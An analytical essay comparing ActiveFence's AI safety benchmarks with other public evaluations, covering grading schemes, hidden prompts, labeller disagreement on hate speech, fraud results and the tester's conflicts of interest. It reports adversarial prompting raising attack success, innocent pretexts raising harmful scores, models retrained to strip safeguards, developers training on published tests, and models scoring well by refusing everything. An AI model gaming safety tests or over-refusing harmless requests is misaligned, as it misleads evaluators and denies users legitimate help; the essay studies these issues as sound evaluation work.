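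MLCommons turns each model's unsafe rate into a grade. A rate of 0.1% or less earns "Excellent". The other grades depend on a ratio:

$$\text{relative score} = \frac{\text{model's unsafe rate}}{\text{reference unsafe rate}}$$

As its reference rate, MLCommons uses the worse of the rates from the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights. A model's relative score is its own rate of unsafe answers divided by that reference rate. A score of 0.5 or less is graded "Very Good" and a score of 3 or more is graded "Poor". If the reference rate were 2%, a model at 1% would be "Very Good" and one at 6% "Poor". The AI labellers tend to mark safe answers as unsafe, but this raises both rates, so the error partly cancels out. Even so, Ghosh and colleagues warn that a model's margin of error can span more than one grade.

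The closest parallel to ActiveFence is Aymara, a start-up that also sells safety testing. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) gives the exact version of every model, the test dates and the full text of the ten policies that defined an unsafe answer. Aymara's software wrote 250 prompts and scored the answers. The company dropped 24 prompts on which the software had applied its policy inconsistently, leaving 4,520 answers. A human rater checked 226 of these answers without seeing the software's labels and agreed with the software on 93% of them. Average safety scores ranged from 86.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 52.4% for Cohere's Command R.

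Aymara's evaluation used the same AI model to write the prompts and judge the answers, so a blind spot in that model could affect both. Contreras also reports that no two models differed significantly, but only because the analysis reduced each model to ten domain averages. With 226 answers per model, the 34-point gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring models has a margin of error of roughly 8 points, so it is almost certainly real. Readers can make both criticisms because Aymara published its method and counts.

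| | Public prompts | Labelling | Results by model | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ActiveFence's 2023 and 2025 comparisons | None | No public rules or checks | Not on its public pages | Not mentioned |
| SimpleSafetyTests, by Vidgen and colleagues | All 100 | Three people per answer | Yes | Not tested |
| AILuminate, by Ghosh and colleagues | 1,200 of 24,000 | AI panel, with human checks and public rules | Yes, as grades | Not graded |
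| Aymara, by Contreras | Samples | AI scorer, with a human check of 5% | Yes | Not tested; refusals count as safe |

### The argument over secret prompts

Evaluators have good reasons to keep risky prompts private. Developers can train a model on a published test, which improves its score without making it much safer. Contreras withheld Aymara's full set for this reason. Abusers can also use published prompts that work. ActiveFence has a stronger case than most for withholding its prompts on these grounds, because it draws on tactics that real offenders use. If it published the code words it had tested for child exploitation, it would teach them to newcomers and warn experienced offenders to change them.

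This doesn't justify withholding the rest of the method. An abuser gains almost nothing from the names of the tested models, the number of prompts in each harm area or a rule on whether a bare refusal to a suicidal user counts as safe. Gray Swan, another company that tests AI models, keeps the test items for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private but publishes an account of the method and a results page for each of 78 model releases. The UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) did not publish the prompts used in its fraud study but offered them to verified researchers.

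MLCommons doesn't reveal which AI models make up its labelling panel, because a developer who knew could use the same panel as a filter and get a perfect score for an unsafe model. But it publishes the written rules the panel applies, and ActiveFence could publish its own.

ActiveFence could also say how many of its 20,000 prompts from 2023 were originals. Ghosh and colleagues list "prompt perturbation bulking", which means inflating a test with small variations on the same prompts, among the ways a benchmark can mislead. They recommend stating the number of original prompts and templates, which would not reveal their content.

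### Do other tests agree about fraud?

According to OffSeq's automated summary, the seven models in ActiveFence's 2025 test handled fraud comparatively well. Two outside studies from about the same period broadly support this.

*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), a study for the AI Security Institute, tested 14 models in conversations of 12 fixed prompts each, covering a fraud from planning to evading detection. An AI grader scored each of 20,088 differently configured evaluations from 1 to 6 for how directly a criminal could use the answer. A refusal scored 1, generic information 2 and ready-to-use material 4. Of the answers, 88.5% scored 1 or 2, and 5.6% scored 4 or more.

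Two of the 14 models were "uncensored", meaning that third parties had retrained them to remove their safeguards, and 22.5% of their answers scored at least 4. In *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, a summary on its website, the AI Security Institute says that the most harmful answers came almost entirely from open-weight models with weakened or removed guardrails. The paper's figures are hard to reconcile with that claim. The two uncensored models seem to account for about one answer in 15, so they would have produced only about a quarter of the ready-to-use material. The other 12 models would then have produced such material in about 4% of their answers, which is still low.

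The institute's results only partly support ActiveFence's finding, because it tested only fraud and cannot show that models handle fraud better than other harms. Its scoring may also differ from that of other testers. It gives a generic answer to an openly criminal question a 2, which looks harmless, but another tester's rules might count the same answer as unsafe. The average score rose by 0.86 points when the prompts hid their purpose behind an innocent pretext, such as research for a security talk.

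Aymara's malicious use policy, which covers phishing, scams and fraud, averaged 91.8% safe answers, the second-highest of its ten policies. Vidgen and colleagues found the opposite in 2023, when scams and fraud had the highest unsafe rate of their five areas, at 25%. Models may have improved since then, although many of those tested in 2023 were small open models with few or no safeguards. On balance, the fraud finding is plausible for 2025.

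### Why a hate speech rate depends on the labeller

The hate speech finding has less support. OffSeq's summary presents hate speech as a weakness, based on the ambiguous 68% figure. In Aymara's test, however, 91.1% of answers in the hate speech and bias category were safe, among the best results for any policy. ActiveFence may have used harder prompts or set a different threshold for unsafe answers, and a study of automatic moderation shows how much that threshold can matter.

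In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) gave the same sentences to seven systems that detect hate speech. They built more than 1.3 million sentences by combining "all" or "some", one of 125 groups, a hateful phrase and sometimes a call to harm the group. They also included neutral and positive sentences as a control. Each system gave a score from 0 to 1 for how confident it was that a sentence was hateful. The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Google's Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service.

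The gap was wider for some targets, with averages for attacks on "woke people" ranging from 0.417 to 0.943. The systems also disagreed about slurs in sentences that praised the targeted group. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's summary of the study, *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's service treated the slurs as harmful, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment.

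A system with an average score of 0.514 does not necessarily flag half of the sentences as unsafe, because that depends on the cut-off. But the study kept the text constant and changed only the judge, so the differences in scores must come from the judges.

Written rules can differ in the same way. AILuminate's rules count an answer as hate only if it demeans people for sensitive personal characteristics, and they allow insults about someone's profession or political affiliation. Suppose a model writes the requested insult for 50 of 100 hate speech prompts, and 20 of those insults target political groups. The unsafe rate is 30% under AILuminate's rules and 50% under a rule that covers every group. Even if ActiveFence confirmed that 68% of answers to its hate speech prompts were unsafe, the figure would mean little without the company's definition of hate speech.

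ActiveFence's extremism specialists might well be better judges than any of the seven systems, particularly of coded language. Their expertise would help them interpret a sentence, but people who agree on its meaning can still disagree about whether political insults should count.

### The picture in 2026

Newer tests suggest that ActiveFence's 44% is neither surprisingly high nor surprisingly low. In January 2026, *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2* gave these safety scores for five models on language tasks, where higher is safer:

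| Model | Standard benchmarks | Adversarial tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.6% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.1% | 41.2% |
| Doubao 1.8 | 82.1% | 31.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.2% | 33.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 66.6% | 46.4% |

The average safe rates are 82% on the standard benchmarks and 41% on the adversarial tests. ActiveFence's unsafe rate of 44% corresponds to a safe rate of 56%, which falls between them. This doesn't confirm its figure, since the models and prompts differ. Results also depend on how much effort a tester puts into the prompts. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study by the testing company PRISM Eval, whose software raised the success rate of its prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five rounds of revision.

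The January results also have problems, because the researchers tested Qwen3-VL while using two other Qwen models to run the evaluation. They used one to remove easy prompts from three of the benchmarks, which probably made Qwen3-VL's results worse because the remaining prompts were difficult for a related model. They used the other to label most of the benchmark answers, which could have made Qwen3-VL's results better or worse.

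The safety index that Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026 fills the gap in the last column of the earlier comparison table. It combines four public evaluations with the company's own adversarial test, and it scores responses to harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Suppose the score used hypothetical weights of 70% for refusing harmful requests and 30% for answering harmless ones. A model that refuses everything would score 70, while one that refuses 90% of the harmful requests and answers 95% of the harmless ones would score 91.5. If only harmful requests counted, the model that refuses everything would score higher, by 100 to 90.

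MLCommons addresses the same problem by forbidding developers to tune a model to refuse questions about the tested topics. A developer that breaks its rules risks a permanent ban. ActiveFence's public pages describe neither kind of safeguard. The company, now called Alice, is one of the partners that supported the risk taxonomy Artificial Analysis released with the index.

### What ActiveFence can add

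ActiveFence is strongest in the areas where public test data are scarcest. *SafetyPrompts*, by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, reviewed 144 open datasets for LLM safety and found that 113 were only in English. About half were handwritten, mostly by the researchers who published them, and very few contained natural conversations between people and chatbots.

ActiveFence's analysts have years of experience with real abuse, and the company tested seven languages in 2023, when SimpleSafetyTests covered only English. The first version of AILuminate and Aymara's study were also in English. Testing in other languages takes more than translation. MLCommons let its suppliers use machine translation for planned Hindi prompts, but the suppliers had only a lay understanding of the culture, so it commissioned the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech to write new ones with social workers, psychologists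 and journalists. A company with specialists in many languages could do this kind of work well.

A specialist's prompt is still a guess at what an offender would ask a chatbot, though, so knowledge of abusers isn't quite the same as data from real conversations.

### How independent is the tester?

ActiveFence called its 2023 review the first independent benchmark of LLM safety. This is probably fair in the narrow sense that no model developer ran the test. But the company sells testing and guardrails, and many of the developers whose models it might test are its customers. Alice's *AI Security Reference* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google and Meta among these customers. According to SiliconANGLE, Alice's researchers test models from Anthropic, Google and Cohere before release.

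These interests could bias a comparison in opposite directions. High unsafe rates help to sell guardrails, so the company has a reason to choose difficult prompts and strict labelling rules. But it also has a reason not to embarrass its customers, and it can leave out a model, drop a harm area or withhold the names without falsifying anything.

A customer could also gain an unintended advantage. If ActiveFence tests a developer's model before release and the developer fixes the failures, the model will do well in a later comparison that uses similar prompts. Some of that improvement would be real, but some might apply only to the kinds of prompt ActiveFence likes to use, which would make a rival that had never hired the company look worse than it deserved.

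There is little public evidence of bias. ActiveFence's own product came first in its guardrail benchmark, but the company may just have built it to stop the kinds of attack it tests for. Its choice of which models to name is more suggestive. ActiveFence has publicly criticised one LLM by name, DeepSeek V3, and DeepSeek does not appear on Alice's customer list. The company's public pages do not name the models in the 2023 and 2025 comparisons. This pattern could reflect a wish to protect customers, or a wish for press coverage in early 2025, when DeepSeek was in the news.

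Other testers have conflicts of interest too. The AILuminate paper lists employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA among its many authors, and companies that sponsored the benchmark could choose to include their systems in the first results. Aymara used its own product to score its own study. Both published results by model, so readers can look for favouritism.

Cohere's models would be a good test of whether ActiveFence favors its customers. Cohere began working with ActiveFence in 2022, before either comparison, and outside testers have not rated its models highly. SimpleSafetyTests found that Cohere's Command gave unsafe answers to 10% of the prompts without the safety instruction, compared with 2% or less for the other three closed models. Two years later, Command R came last of the 20 models in Aymara's study. If ActiveFence tested a Cohere model and ranked it near the top, it would need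 to explain why, while a low rank would be decent evidence that it doesn't favor customers.
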